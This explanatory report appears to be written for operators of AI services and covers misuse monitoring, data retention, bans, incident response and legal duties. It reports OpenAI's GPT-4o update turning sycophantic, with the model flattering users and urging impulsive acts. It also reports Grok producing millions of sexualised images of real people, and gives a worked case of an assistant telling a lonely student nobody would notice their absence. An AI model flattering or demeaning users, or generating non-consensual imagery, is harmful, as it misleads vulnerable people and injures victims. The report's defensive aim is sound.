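Google logs prompts only for customers without an invoiced billing account, so the logging covers a small company that pays by card but not a large one that pays by invoice. This exemption is odd because payment method is a weak indicator of risk, and an attacker could do more damage with a large customer's stolen credentials than with a small customer's.

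The most practical detail for the example company is that, under Amazon's rules, AWS sends its questions to the email address on the account and may suspend access if nobody answers. If that address belongs to an engineer who has left, the message could go unread and the whole service could lose access to its model.

### Hashed identifiers for single users

A provider that receives no user identifiers sees the example service as a single account that produces about 1,000 harmful responses a day, which makes the service look like a very bad customer. With identifiers, the provider might find that 20 of the service's 100,000 users are responsible for most of the deliberate abuse.

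Anthropic's *API Safeguards Tools* advises operators to hash any identifier they pass on. The operator's software turns the account number into a code such as "7f3a91" and sends the code with each request. The same user always gets the same code, so the provider can group that person's requests without learning who the person is. When the provider reports a violation under 7f3a91, the operator looks up the account and takes action.

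An ordinary hash of an email address gives weak protection, because anyone with a list of addresses can hash them all and look for a match. The operator should use a keyed hash, which also requires a secret that only the operator holds. The operator should not change that secret without good reason, because every user would get a new hash and the provider could no longer connect them to earlier abuse.

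The operator can use this information too. Microsoft's *Use Risks & Safety monitoring in Azure OpenAI Studio (preview)* describes a dashboard that uses it to detect potentially abusive users and show how their number changes over time.

Identifiers help only if accounts are hard to replace. A user who opens five free accounts gets five identifiers, and a dishonest operator could give one abuser a new identifier for every request, so the provider still has to watch the operator's traffic as a whole.

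### When a customer wants nothing stored

Looking for patterns across conversations requires a record of them, and many customers don't want the provider to keep one. A law firm's prompts can contain privileged documents, and a drug company's can contain unpublished safety reports. Under zero data retention, the provider doesn't store prompts or responses after returning the answer.

This removes most of the evidence. Even under such agreements, Anthropic keeps its safety classifiers' results to enforce its policy, so it can still count an account's flags. But nobody can reread the text to check whether the flags were right. In the example service, 84% of the first checker's flags are wrong, so an unchecked count would be a poor basis for closing an account.

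Since 9 June 2026, Anthropic has required customers on every platform to accept 30-day retention of their conversations with its most capable models, Fable 5 and others of that class. By default, none of its staff can read these conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can open them through a controlled process, for example after an automated flag, and a log that the reviewers cannot alter records every access. In a risk report quoted by Axios, Anthropic said it expected the decision to be unpopular and to put its business at risk.

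In August, by contrast, OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) presented Private Safety Processing, which automatically checks related interactions while the content stays on the customer's infrastructure, or on OpenAI's, encrypted with keys the customer controls. OpenAI receives only the category and severity of an alert. The exception is images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material, which OpenAI keeps for review and reporting.

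OpenAI can use that signal to decide on enforcement, so it might restrict a customer over text that none of its employees has seen. The customer might then have to reveal confidential material to appeal. This arrangement is probably better for most law firms than permanent storage, even though they lose some of the privacy if there is a dispute.

### Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

Anthropic announced its own compromise on 1 September. *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), a system that keeps the monitoring data in the customer's cloud storage. The customer can hold the encryption keys, set the access rules and keep the audit log. Anthropic opened a public beta of EFS to eligible customers on 23 November.

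Neither Anthropic nor its cloud partners keep a copy of the conversation data once it has reached the customer's storage. Automated systems analyse a rolling window of traffic for serious misuse, including attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons capabilities and signs of stolen credentials. When they find a pattern, they create a Safety Case, an alert that contains no prompts or responses. The customer can feed these alerts into its existing security software. The customer's security team then reviews the flagged transcripts and reports back to Anthropic, according to *Anthropic’s Claude Misuse Beta* (Abdullahi, 2026).

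This approach suits cases of stolen credentials well, because a request made with a stolen key looks ordinary by itself and the customer, as the victim, has good reason to investigate. A system like this might have warned the businesses whose accounts Storm-2139 was reselling.

Sending alerts to the customer works less well if the customer's own managers are directing the misuse, because the alerts go to people who want to hide it and Anthropic has to rely on their report. An honest customer might also have nobody to read the alerts. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that customers now have to staff the alert queue themselves. It also notes that Anthropic does not disclose the length of the monitoring window, so customers can't tell how slowly an attacker would have to work to avoid detection.

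Anthropic may keep flagged inputs and outputs for up to two years even when a customer has zero data retention, under a general exception in its *API and data retention*. This seems to conflict with the promise that customers hold the only copy under EFS, so a customer with strict obligations should have its contract state whether the exception applies. EFS customers also lose some features, such as submitting large batches of requests for later processing and running Anthropic's hosted agents.

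Many customers are still in transition. Under Anthropic's *Covered Models*, eligible organisations can get temporary zero data retention for their internal business applications, but Anthropic can withdraw it in response to misuse. This arrangement ends on Bedrock on 31 December 2026. Microsoft Foundry is not yet supported.

None of this helps the pupil much. The misuse Anthropic names is hacking, biological weapons and stolen credentials, so the example company would still need to keep enough records of its own to find a bullying campaign. It could store flagged conversations for 30 days, restrict who can open them and tell users that it does so.

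### Warnings, throttling, bans and appeals

Anthropic advises operators to warn, throttle or suspend users who repeatedly break its rules. A warning takes little effort and is easy to reverse, and it may be enough for someone whose violations were a brief lapse. It should name the rule and the kind of request that broke it, because users can't learn what they did wrong from a phrase like "unusual activity".

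Throttling, which limits how many requests a user can send, is useful against repeated attempts. Someone who needs 300 tries to make a jailbreak likely can make them in an evening, but at ten requests a day they would need a month, which gives the operator time to notice. Throttling does little against a user who needs the model to write only one cruel message.

An operator can also remove a single ability from an account. Before launching its computer use tool, Anthropic found that the tool could increase spam, so it built an option to disable it for accounts that show signs of misuse. The example service could stop a user from writing messages to named people but still help that user with chemistry homework.

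A ban is the strongest measure a service can take alone, and it needs an appeal process that works. Anthropic requires banned users to log in to reach the appeal form. Users with personal plans can still export their data or delete their account after a ban for breaking its usage policy. An operator that copies this arrangement has to keep the login page working for banned users. It also needs another route for people whose accounts have been stolen, since they may be unable to log in.

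Someone other than the person who imposed the ban should review the appeal, with access to the conversation as well as the score, because otherwise the second decision will mostly repeat the first.

### What the published counts can show

Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) reports that the company banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026, almost eight times the 1.45 million it banned in the previous half-year. Anthropic banned 690,000 accounts in the first half of 2025 (*System Trust and Reporting*, 2025) and 1.1 million in the second half of 2024 (*Platform Security*, 2025).

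The count could have risen eightfold without abuse growing as much, because Anthropic might have improved its detection or one group might have opened millions of fake accounts. Anthropic has also changed how it describes the count. In 2025 it tied the count to violations of its usage policy, but since January 2026 the description has also covered breaches of its terms of service and its rules on supported regions. The total may therefore include users whose only violation was signing up from an unsupported country, as well as people who planned cyberattacks.

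The appeal figures are just as easy to misread. In the second half of 2025, users filed 52,000 appeals and Anthropic overturned 1,700 bans, which is about 3% of appeals and 0.1% of the 1.45 million bans. Neither percentage is an error rate, because many wrongly banned users might have opened another account or gone to a competitor instead of appealing. If 5% of the bans had been wrong, that would be 72,500 accounts, more than the total number of appeals.

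Anthropic also publishes how many reports it makes to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the US clearing house for reports of child sexual abuse material. That number does not measure how often its models produce harmful output, because Anthropic uses hash matching to find known abuse images among users' uploads, and a report can concern one of those images rather than anything a model produced. The count can also rise either because more people offend or because Anthropic detects more of the abuse that was already occurring.

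An operator could publish more useful figures with little extra effort by separating bans by reason, counting people rather than accounts where it can link accounts to the same person, and having a second reviewer recheck a random sample of bans that nobody appealed. The sample would let the operator estimate wrongful bans, which it cannot do from appeals alone.

### Tumbler Ridge and referral to the police

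According to Canadian police, an 18-year-old killed eight people and injured about 25 in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026, and then took her own life. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reported that OpenAI had banned the suspect's ChatGPT account in June 2025 without telling the police.

OpenAI's vice president of global policy wrote in a letter to Canada's AI minister that an automated system had detected the account and that human reviewers had then considered both banning it and referring it to the police (O'Leary, 2026). They banned it for breaking the usage policy but made no referral because they did not identify "credible and imminent planning", which was OpenAI's threshold at the time.

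The suspect still had access after the ban through a second account. OpenAI already had a system for finding banned users who return, but the company discovered the second account only after the suspect's name became public. It then gave that account to the police.

OpenAI had begun loosening its referral criteria some months before the letter. The criteria can now cover a user who may pose an imminent risk but has not discussed the target, means and timing of an attack in the chat. Mental health and behavioural experts help assess difficult cases. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would refer the June account under the new criteria. The company also promised direct contacts with Canadian police, better detection of returning users and periodic reviews of the thresholds in its automated systems.

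The change seems justified, because people who plan violence have no reason to give a chatbot a complete plan. But the people who said OpenAI would refer the account today knew what happened next. The letter does not include how many other accounts OpenAI would refer to the police under the looser rule, and without that number nobody can judge the rule's downsides.

Referring users to the police could harm many innocent people. Suppose 1 in 10 million users is preparing an attack, and a rule refers 90% of them along with 1 in 100,000 of everyone else. Among 100 million users, the police would receive 9 correct referrals and about 1,000 wrong ones. Each wrong referral could bring armed officers to the home of a novelist or a teenager in distress. Preventing nine attacks might well justify that, but only if the police can investigate a thousand people carefully. It is also unknown whether a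 referral in June would have prevented the shooting.

If a provider bans a user and does nothing else, it can no longer monitor what they do on that account. If the user comes back under another name, the new account starts with an empty history. When reviewers are worried enough about violence to close an account, they should decide at the same time whether to tell someone and how to recognise the user if they return.

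Under its policy for government requests, OpenAI (2026) gives authorities user data only in response to valid legal process or when it believes in good faith that someone is in danger of death or serious physical injury. But when a company makes a referral on its own initiative, it has to set its own threshold, subject to the law where it operates.

The example company will rarely face such a decision, so it should prepare in advance. It needs a named person who can decide at night, a deputy, the right police contact for each country it serves, and a short form that separates what the user wrote from what the reviewer thinks it means. It should also record each decision not to refer someone, with the reasons, because someone may need to examine it months later.

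## Responding after harmful output has reached people

With both checkers running, about 69 harmful responses a day still reach the example service's users. Many of those users will probably close the app without complaining. The operator has an incident to handle when a user does complain or a school calls.

The work has nine steps. The target times here are suggestions for the most serious incidents, and the clock starts when the report arrives:

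| Step | Owner | Target | Common mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receive the report | Support lead | Read it within 15 minutes | Accepting reports only from account holders |
| Preserve evidence | On-call engineer | 25 minutes | Deleting the conversation first |
| Set severity | Incident lead | 30 minutes | Waiting for certainty |
| Contain the harm | On-call engineer | 45 minutes | Limiting who can use a harmful feature but leaving it on |
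| Find other cases | Abuse analyst | First count in 4 hours | Counting only complaints |
| Help those harmed | A named support worker | First reply in 1 hour | Waiting for the investigation to finish |
| Correct the cause | Product owner, with the provider if the model is at fault | A plan in 1 day | Treating containment as the correction |
| Test the correction | Someone who did not write it | Before the feature returns | Rerunning the original prompt once |
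| Record and publish | Incident lead | Review within 2 weeks of the fix | Reporting only how many accounts the service closed |

Two of these times come from published guides. OWASP's *GenAI Incident Response Guide* (2025) gives 15 minutes as an example target for starting to contain a critical incident. The table uses this as the gap between setting severity and containing the harm. In its *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025), the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), a project of the standards body OASIS, recommends a review one to two weeks after the incident ends.

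The steps overlap in practice. If the person reporting the output may be in danger, helping them comes first, and the engineer can save the log in the meantime. In a small company, one person will be responsible for several steps. OWASP suggests a response team of five to seven people for organisations with fewer than 200 employees, with a backup contact for each role.

The operator should also decide in advance which features the on-call engineer can switch off without further approval. CoSAI makes an engineer responsible for taking a model offline and an incident commander accountable for it, and has them consult the legal team. Finding a lawyer at three in the morning could easily use up the 15 minutes.

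### Evidence that nobody can regenerate

A language model may never write the same response twice, so CoSAI advises services to keep the raw output together with the system prompt, the user's prompts and the other settings. It also lists the model version, any tool calls and retrieved documents as useful log fields. The operator should add the classifier's score, the threshold at the time and what the app displayed. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre's *Insufficient security incident response* warns that such evidence can disappear if nobody has planned to collect it.

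CoSAI also wants investigators to copy the evidence before containing the harm. Its containment measures include resetting an assistant's memory and purging its conversation history, either of which could erase the only record of what happened. Switching off a feature leaves the log intact, so an engineer can do that at once and copy the evidence afterwards. Suspected child sexual abuse images need a separate procedure, because the law restricts who may copy them.

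The analyst can also use the saved conversation to start looking for other cases. OWASP recommends hashing malicious prompts to detect variations, but an ordinary hash finds only exact copies. Searching for prompts with similar meaning, which OWASP also suggests, is more useful here. The analyst should also read a random sample of conversations that used the same feature and model version, since many people who received a harmful response will never report it. If the operator stores no conversations, the best it can do is write to everyone who used the feature.

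### Where the incident guides stop

OWASP notes that NIST defines a cyber incident as a threat to information or information systems, or a breach of security policy. OWASP's own definition covers any event in which an AI system's behaviour leads to harmful results, even without an attacker. One of its examples is Air Canada's chatbot, which invented a refund policy for bereaved passengers. A Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to compensate a customer.

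Even so, the detailed guidance is mostly about attackers. OWASP's three chapters on particular kinds of event cover attacks on AI systems, supply chains and model providers. CoSAI lists harmful outputs and deepfakes as types of incident, but its six sample playbooks are all for other problems, such as poisoned training data and injected instructions.

Both guides also tell organisations to communicate with affected users and customers. The pupil in the classmate's message and the neighbour in the faked photograph may be neither users nor customers. An operator that adopts either guide has to write its own procedure for victims outside the service, including a way for them to prove that an image shows them without having to send it repeatedly.

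### Choosing a containment tool

The operator has six main ways to stop more harm while it looks for the cause. Apart from the rollback, the times are rough estimates:

| Tool | Time to take effect | Side effects |
|---|---|---|
| Disable the feature | Minutes | Stops all the harmless uses too |
| Tighten a threshold | Minutes | More wrong blocks, and no help if the classifier gives the harm a low score |
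| Change the system prompt | Minutes to hours | The model may ignore it, and unrelated answers may change |
| Add a classifier rule | Hours for a written rule, weeks for a newly trained classifier | Misses new wordings and catches some innocent ones |
| Roll back the model | About a day for OpenAI in 2025 | Brings back the old version's faults |
| Retrain the model | Weeks or longer | Can create new faults, so it needs full release testing |

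The effect of a stricter threshold is fairly easy to calculate. Suppose the example service lowers the first checker's threshold, so that its detection rate rises from 95% to 98% and its false-positive rate from 0.5% to 2%. If the second checker stays the same and the two checkers' errors are independent, the pair misses about 40 harmful responses a day instead of 69, and wrongly blocks about 1,000 harmless ones instead of 250. That is roughly 26 extra wrong blocks for each extra harmful response stopped. An operator who considers a missed harm 99 times as bad as a wrong block should accept that, at least for a few days. The second checker would also have to read about 21,000 responses a day instead of 5,945, so someone should check that it can handle the load.

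It makes sense to start with the fastest measure that covers the whole harm, then replace it with a narrower one. An engineer might switch off image editing the same night and restore it a few days later with a filter that blocks edits to pictures of real people. Each temporary measure needs an end date and an owner, or it will stay in place for months after everyone has forgotten the reason for it.

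The example company can roll back only if its provider still offers the earlier version. It should find out in advance how long the provider keeps old versions available.

### OpenAI's rollback of GPT-4o

OpenAI used two of these tools in April 2025, after an update made GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT, noticeably sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

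A fuller account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), contains the dates:

- On Thursday 24 April, OpenAI began releasing the update, and it finished on Friday.
- Over the next two days, staff watched early usage, internal signals and user feedback. By Sunday 27 April they could see that the model wasn't behaving as they expected.
- Late on Sunday night, they changed the system prompt to reduce the harm quickly.
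- On Monday 28 April, they began restoring the previous version. This took around 24 hours, because they wanted to keep the service stable.
- On Friday 2 May, OpenAI published the account.

The rollback took about three times as long as OWASP's example target of eight hours for restoring service after a critical incident. OWASP's four-hour target for removing the cause looks even less realistic for a fault that came from training. An operator should probably keep the 15-minute target for containment and set the later targets after a rehearsal.

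OpenAI's update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company's tentative explanation is that together these changes weakened the main signal that had limited sycophancy.

The warning signs before launch were weak. Tests on fixed sets of prompts looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and launched anyway. The user trial was especially poorly suited to detecting this fault because people often enjoy flattery, so a test of how much users like the answers tends to favour a more sycophantic model.

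OpenAI then changed its release checks. It can now block a launch based on testers' judgement of behaviour problems, such as deception or an unreliable personality, even when the user trial looks good. The company also promised to add sycophancy tests, try some updates with volunteers first, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations. It had not announced this update beforehand, because it expected the change to be small.

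Willison (2025) had called the first statement "relatively thin" and compared the second to a good post-mortem of a service outage. The comparison is fair, but the harm from an outage mostly ends when the service returns, while someone who made a bad decision with a sycophantic model's encouragement still has to live with it after the model is fixed. OpenAI does not estimate how many people the update harmed, or describe any search for the worst conversations or any attempt to contact anyone. That search would have been hard with so many users and such a diffuse fault, but the company could have begun with conversations about suicide or stopping medication.

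### The Grok images: how many there were

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, makes the chatbot Grok, which people can use on the social network X. On 29 December 2025 X introduced a feature for altering photographs of real people, according to Newswav's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images*. Users asked Grok to undress strangers, celebrities and children, and it posted the results in public. Requests peaked on 2 January at 199,612, a count by the firm Peryton Intelligence that appears in Briefly's *Grok AI generated about 3m sexualised images this month, research says*.

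There are two main estimates of the scale. The New York Times' *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (2026) counted more than 4.4 million images from Grok in nine days and conservatively estimated that at least 41%, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women. The other estimate, by the campaign group the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), covered 11 days and included images of men and children. The CCDH used AI to help classify a sample of 20,000 images and found that 12,995 were sexualised, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. Applying that share to a total of about 4.6 million images gives an estimate of 3 million.

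The sample is large enough to make the estimate of 3 million fairly precise, provided that the images were classified accurately. The CCDH's estimate of 23,000 images that probably show children is much less certain. It is based on only about 100 images in the sample, so sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 18,000 to 28,000. Classification errors also matter more when so few images belong to the category. If the AI had wrongly labelled just 1 in 1,000 of the other images as showing children, it would have added about 20 images to those 100, unless people checked every image it flagged.

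Later accounts have dropped some of these qualifications. The AI-generated summary in OECD's *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026), an entry in a public monitor of AI incidents, describes all 3 million images as non-consensual. The CCDH counted sexualised images, which could include pictures of consenting adults. Even a much lower figure would be appalling, but an operator that publishes its own count should state exactly what it counted.

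### The Grok images: what X and xAI did

The UK's communications regulator, Ofcom, contacted X on 5 January and demanded an explanation by 9 January, according to RTTNews' *UK's Ofcom launches probe into X over online safety concerns*. On 9 January X limited the feature to paying users. On 14 January it added technical restrictions on edits that undress people.

The first restriction came 11 days after launch and changed only who could make the images. Payment details make an abuser easier to trace, but they don't help the woman in the picture. The CCDH estimates that Grok produced about 190 sexualised images a minute over those 11 days. At that rate, about 2,800 more would have appeared even if a team had met OWASP's 15-minute target. Turning off all edits to photographs of people would have stopped most of the harm, though it would also have prevented some harmless uses.

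X's public statement focused on users. A spokesperson said that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face "the same consequences as if they upload illegal content" (quoted in the Wikipedia article *Grok sexual deepfake scandal*). Banning abusers is reasonable, but when a new feature attracts nearly 200,000 requests in a day, the feature itself needs correcting. Staffing may be part of the explanation. In *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (2026), the legal scholar Suzanne Vergnolle cites a report, based on internal documents, that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025.

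Removal was also incomplete. On 15 January, the day after the second restriction, 29% of the sexualised images of children in the CCDH's sample were still accessible on X. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* adds that when X removed a post, anyone with the image's direct address could still open it. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) described an investigation that found explicit material still on Grok's platform. Hosted images don't show that Grok was still generating new ones, so this finding is stronger evidence that the clean-up failed than that the filter did.

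### Where the Grok investigations stand

Ofcom opened its investigation on 12 January 2026 and has not yet reached a decision. According to the regulation tracker Digital Policy Alert, it also announced its own tests of Grok on X for February and March, using accounts and devices it controlled. Ofcom's October update, *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), reports that the regulator found one problem. Accounts that had not proved their age could access some pornography behind an age gate. X fixed this, and Ofcom says it was not directly related to the reports about Grok. The update gives no results on whether Grok still undresses people. Ofcom has now narrowed the case to X's duties on illegal content and plans another update before the end of the year.

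Ofcom decided in February that xAI was outside its jurisdiction, but the UK's data protection regulator opened formal investigations into both X and xAI on 3 February over their use of personal data (ICO, 2026). Ireland's data regulator announced an inquiry into X two weeks later, according to Chan's *Musk's Grok chatbot faces EU privacy investigation over sexualized deepfake images*. California's attorney general sent xAI a cease-and-desist letter on 16 January, and Digital Policy Alert's *California Attorney General investigation into xAI* lists that case as still under investigation.

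The European Commission opened its case on 26 January to find out whether X had properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok, according to the European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026). An official said at the time that X's measures had not convinced the Commission. The case was still undecided on 3 December, when Vergnolle wrote that none of X's three annual risk reports had assessed Grok and that one had rated the spread of child sexual abuse material a "low risk item".

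Nearly a year later, none of these regulators appears to have issued a final decision establishing what went wrong. Victims and operators who want to learn from the case can't wait that long.

### Copies that the service can't recall

An operator can delete an image only from computers it controls. By the time someone complains, other people may have saved the image to a phone, sent it in a private message or posted a screenshot on another site. The operator can't see most of those copies.

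The service can at least remove every copy and link it controls. For an image, that means the post, the stored file, the thumbnails, any shared links and the copies that delivery networks keep to speed up loading. An employee should then open the image's direct address in a browser, without logging in, to check that it is gone. This takes a minute and would have revealed the problem the CCDH found on X.

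Hash sharing helps with copies elsewhere online. The operator adds the image's perceptual hash to a list that several services check uploads against, and a close match leads to a block or a review. An adult victim can also start this process through StopNCII, a free service from the UK charity SWGfL that computes the hash on the victim's device.

Sharing an image's hash with other services slows its spread but doesn't end it. Services outside the scheme don't check the list, and heavy cropping or editing can change the hash enough to prevent a match. An abuser who generates thirty versions of an image gives the operator thirty hashes to add. Someone could also submit the hash of a lawful photograph, such as an embarrassing picture of a politician, to get it taken down. Because the list contains no images, the receiving service should look at a matched image before removing it permanently.

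Regulators increasingly expect services to take such measures. Ofcom (2026) warned technology companies in September that they had only weeks left to introduce measures against the spread of illegal intimate images and deepfakes.

Hashes do little to contain the message to the classmate, because anyone can retype it or send a screenshot. The operator can give the school the exact text, the time and a case number, and explain that the message may still be on other phones.

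### A severity decision on a Monday evening

Suppose the example company changes its system prompt on a Friday to make the assistant's feedback more honest. On Monday at 20:00, a parent writes that the assistant, while helping their child with a diary entry, said, "Nobody in your year would notice if you stopped turning up." The child had answered, "Then I won't."

By 20:25 the engineer has saved the conversation and both versions of the system prompt. The incident lead then scores four kinds of impact from 1 to 4. OWASP's rule is that the highest score sets the severity of the whole incident, and it lets organisations adapt the categories:

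| Impact | What the team knows at 20:25 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Danger to a person | An isolated student has written something that could mean suicide | 4 |
| People affected | One known, though every user has the new prompt | 2 |
| Spread | A private conversation, with no sign of copies | 1 |
| Service | Everything else works | 1 |

The incident is critical because its highest score is 4. Using the average, which is 2, would put the report in a queue for Tuesday. "Then I won't" might only mean skipping school, but it is much safer to start with a high score and lower it than to start low and raise it. The lead can lower the score after someone has spoken to the parent.

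The rule can also inflate severity scores. Almost any harmful response could conceivably endanger somebody, and if every report scores 4, the on-call staff will stop hurrying. The lead should base a 4 on something in the evidence, such as the student's reply, and record it.

The support worker calls the parent at once and gives them the number of a crisis line. Switching off the diary feature would leave other unhappy students with an error message, so the engineer restores Thursday's system prompt instead. For that night, the engineer also replaces the assistant's replies in diary conversations with a kind, fixed message that lists sources of help. Both changes are live by 20:40.

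Before midnight the analyst has read all 60 similar diary conversations since Friday and found a comparable insult in six, including the one the parent reported. The company emails the other five students to say the assistant's reply was wrong and to offer them a person to talk to. The email doesn't quote the diary, since a parent or sibling might share the inbox.

### Turning the incident into a regression test

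On Tuesday the engineer runs the diary conversation 100 times with each system prompt. The new prompt produces ten insults and the old one produces one, so Friday's change was very probably the main cause, but restoring the old prompt has not removed the problem. The team adds an instruction on how to answer people who feel excluded, and adds the insult to the borderline examples in the classifier's policy.

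A regression test checks that a fault the team has corrected does not come back. CoSAI recommends attempts to reproduce the original attack, and the same idea works for a malfunction, but the number of attempts matters a great deal. If the model still insulted the student 10% of the time, 20 reruns would all be clean with probability 0.9^20, or about 12%. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 1%, the team needs *n* clean runs in a row, where

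0.99^*n* ≤ 0.05,

which gives *n* = 299. Getting the same confidence for a rate below 0.1% would take 2,995 runs.

The team writes 30 variants of the conversation and runs each one ten times, because 300 runs of a single conversation would show little about any other. Some change the student's age or the reason for the loneliness, some are in Polish, and some put the sad remark in the fifth message instead of the first. If none of the 300 runs produces harmful output, the average failure rate across those 30 variants is probably below 1%, but a variant nobody thought of could still fail.

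For each run, the team records whether the model wrote an insult and whether the user would have seen it. If the team recorded only what the user would have seen, a strict filter could hide the fact that the model was getting worse, and the fault would reappear the next time someone loosened the filter's threshold.

The team also tests 100 harmless requests that the correction might make the assistant handle badly, such as a bullying scene for a school play, blunt criticism of an essay and a diary entry about a dead grandparent. The correction fails if the assistant refuses more than two of them or answers a request for criticism with only praise. The second condition matters because an instruction to be gentler could easily produce a milder form of the sycophancy seen in OpenAI's GPT-4o.

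The diary feature returns on Wednesday, after someone who did not write the correction has run the whole test set. From then on, the set runs automatically before every change to the model, system prompt, classifier or threshold. The team replaces the student's name, school and other identifying details before adding the conversation to the test set, and sends the same edited version to the model provider with the results.

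## Legal duties to prevent, remove and report

An operator can choose most of its own target times for an incident, but the law sets some of them. The relevant laws mostly concern illegal content, sexual images and danger to life, so few of them reach the cruel message to the classmate. These are the main duties in the UK, the EU and the US as of December 2026:

| Duty | Who must comply | Trigger and deadline | Highest penalty | Records |
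|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prevent illegal content (UK Online Safety Act) | Search services and services where users share content | Assess risks before launch and before major changes | £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue | Risk assessments, measures and reviews |
| Prevent sexual deepfakes and child abuse images (EU AI Act) | Providers and users of AI systems | Continuous since 2 December 2026 | €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover | No specific list; tests of the safeguards are the obvious evidence |
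| Respond to suicidal users (California's SB 243) | Operators of companion chatbots | Refer the user to a crisis service when they express suicidal thoughts | Actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater | A published protocol and a count of referrals |
| Remove intimate images (US TAKE IT DOWN Act) | "Covered platforms" | 48 hours from a valid request | $53,088 per violation | The request, its number and the time of removal |
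| Report child sexual abuse material (US federal law) | Online service providers | As soon as reasonably possible after learning of it | $850,000 for a first failure, $1 million for later ones | The reported content, for one year |
| Report serious incidents (EU AI Act) | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the code of practice | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover | The incident file, for five years under the code |

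### The gap in the UK's Online Safety Act

Whether the UK's Online Safety Act covers a chatbot depends on its features, not on how dangerous it is. According to Ofcom's *AI chatbots and online regulation* (2025), a chatbot is outside the Act if its users can interact only with the chatbot, it doesn't search multiple websites or databases, and it can't generate pornography. The example service lets users share study guides, which probably brings at least that part of it under the Act. A competitor could run the same model without sharing or web search and have no duties under the Act.

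Even when the rules cover a service, they may not apply to what its model generates. Taylor Wessing's *The applicability of the Online Safety Act to generative AI* raises the question of whether the output of a chatbot that the provider controls is regulated content. The law firm also notes that services are only required to act on content that meets the definition of illegal content. Many offences depend on what a person intended, and a court could not easily assess intent when a model insults a lonely student.

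The government wants to close the gap for standalone chatbots. It took the power to do so in the Crime and Policing Act 2026, and on 8 December it opened a consultation on how to use that power. According to the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Government seeks views to help plug gaps in laws for AI chatbots* (2026), the consultation also covers image, video and audio generators and tools that act for a user. It closes on 26 January 2027, and the government plans to put regulations before Parliament later that year. Newly covered providers would have to assess and reduce the risk of illegal content. In March, the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) expected that they would also have to offer reporting and removal, keep records and review compliance.

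This would let Ofcom investigate a service like the standalone Grok app in the way it is investigating X, which it can't currently do. It would probably not help the bullied pupil, because the government's announcement mentions only illegal content, and the Act covers bullying under separate rules on lawful content that harms children.

### The EU's ban on tools that undress people

Since 2 December 2026, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that make realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity without that person's explicit consent. The person must consent to the generation itself, according to the wording reproduced in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026). A second ban covers child sexual abuse material.

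The bans cover more than apps sold for undressing people. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act*, a press release on the vote, providers may not put such systems on the EU market unless they have adequate technical safeguards. Deployers (organisations that use an AI system in their work) may not use one for this purpose either. Because no filter stops every attempt, whether an ordinary image editor complies depends on what counts as "adequate". The Commission has published draft guidelines on how the bans apply and is taking comments until 8 January 2027. Until the guidelines are final, an operator's best evidence that its safeguards are adequate is a dated record of what it tested and which attempts got through.

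The wording may not cover a common form of abuse. A realistic edit that puts a colleague in a bikini shows neither intimate parts nor sexual activity, but it can be just as humiliating. Many people used Grok to make such edits.

Which authority enforces the ban depends on who built the model. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the European Union's AI Act, the EU's AI Office supervises a system when the same company or group developed both the system and its model. The example company builds on another company's model, so it would normally answer to a national authority. When a system is part of a very large platform such as X, regulators start with the risk assessments that the platform must carry out under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms.

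The European Commission is also looking at how people find these tools, and its *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply* announces requests for information to Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta. This is sensible because the makers of a small undressing app may be hard to trace, while an app store can remove the app for everyone.

Similar bans in the US face a constitutional objection. xAI sued in July to block Minnesota's law against "nudification" technology. Masnick (2026), in *The Worst Person You Know Just Filed A Good First Amendment Lawsuit*, condemns the apps but considers the law far too broad and clearly unconstitutional. A ban on a tool restricts some lawful images along with the abusive ones, so it is harder to defend under US free speech law than a penalty for publishing a particular image.

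### California's crisis protocols

California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, covers companion chatbots, which it defines as systems that give human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over several conversations. It exempts bots used only for purposes such as customer service or productivity. The exemption might cover a homework assistant but not a diary feature that remembers a lonely student's earlier entries.

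An operator may not let its companion chatbot talk to users unless it has a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm. The protocol must include referring users who express thoughts of suicide or self-harm to a crisis service, and the operator must publish details of the protocol. If the operator knows that a user is a minor, it must also take reasonable measures against sexually explicit images and remind the user at least every three hours that they are talking to a machine and should take a break. Anyone injured by a violation can sue.

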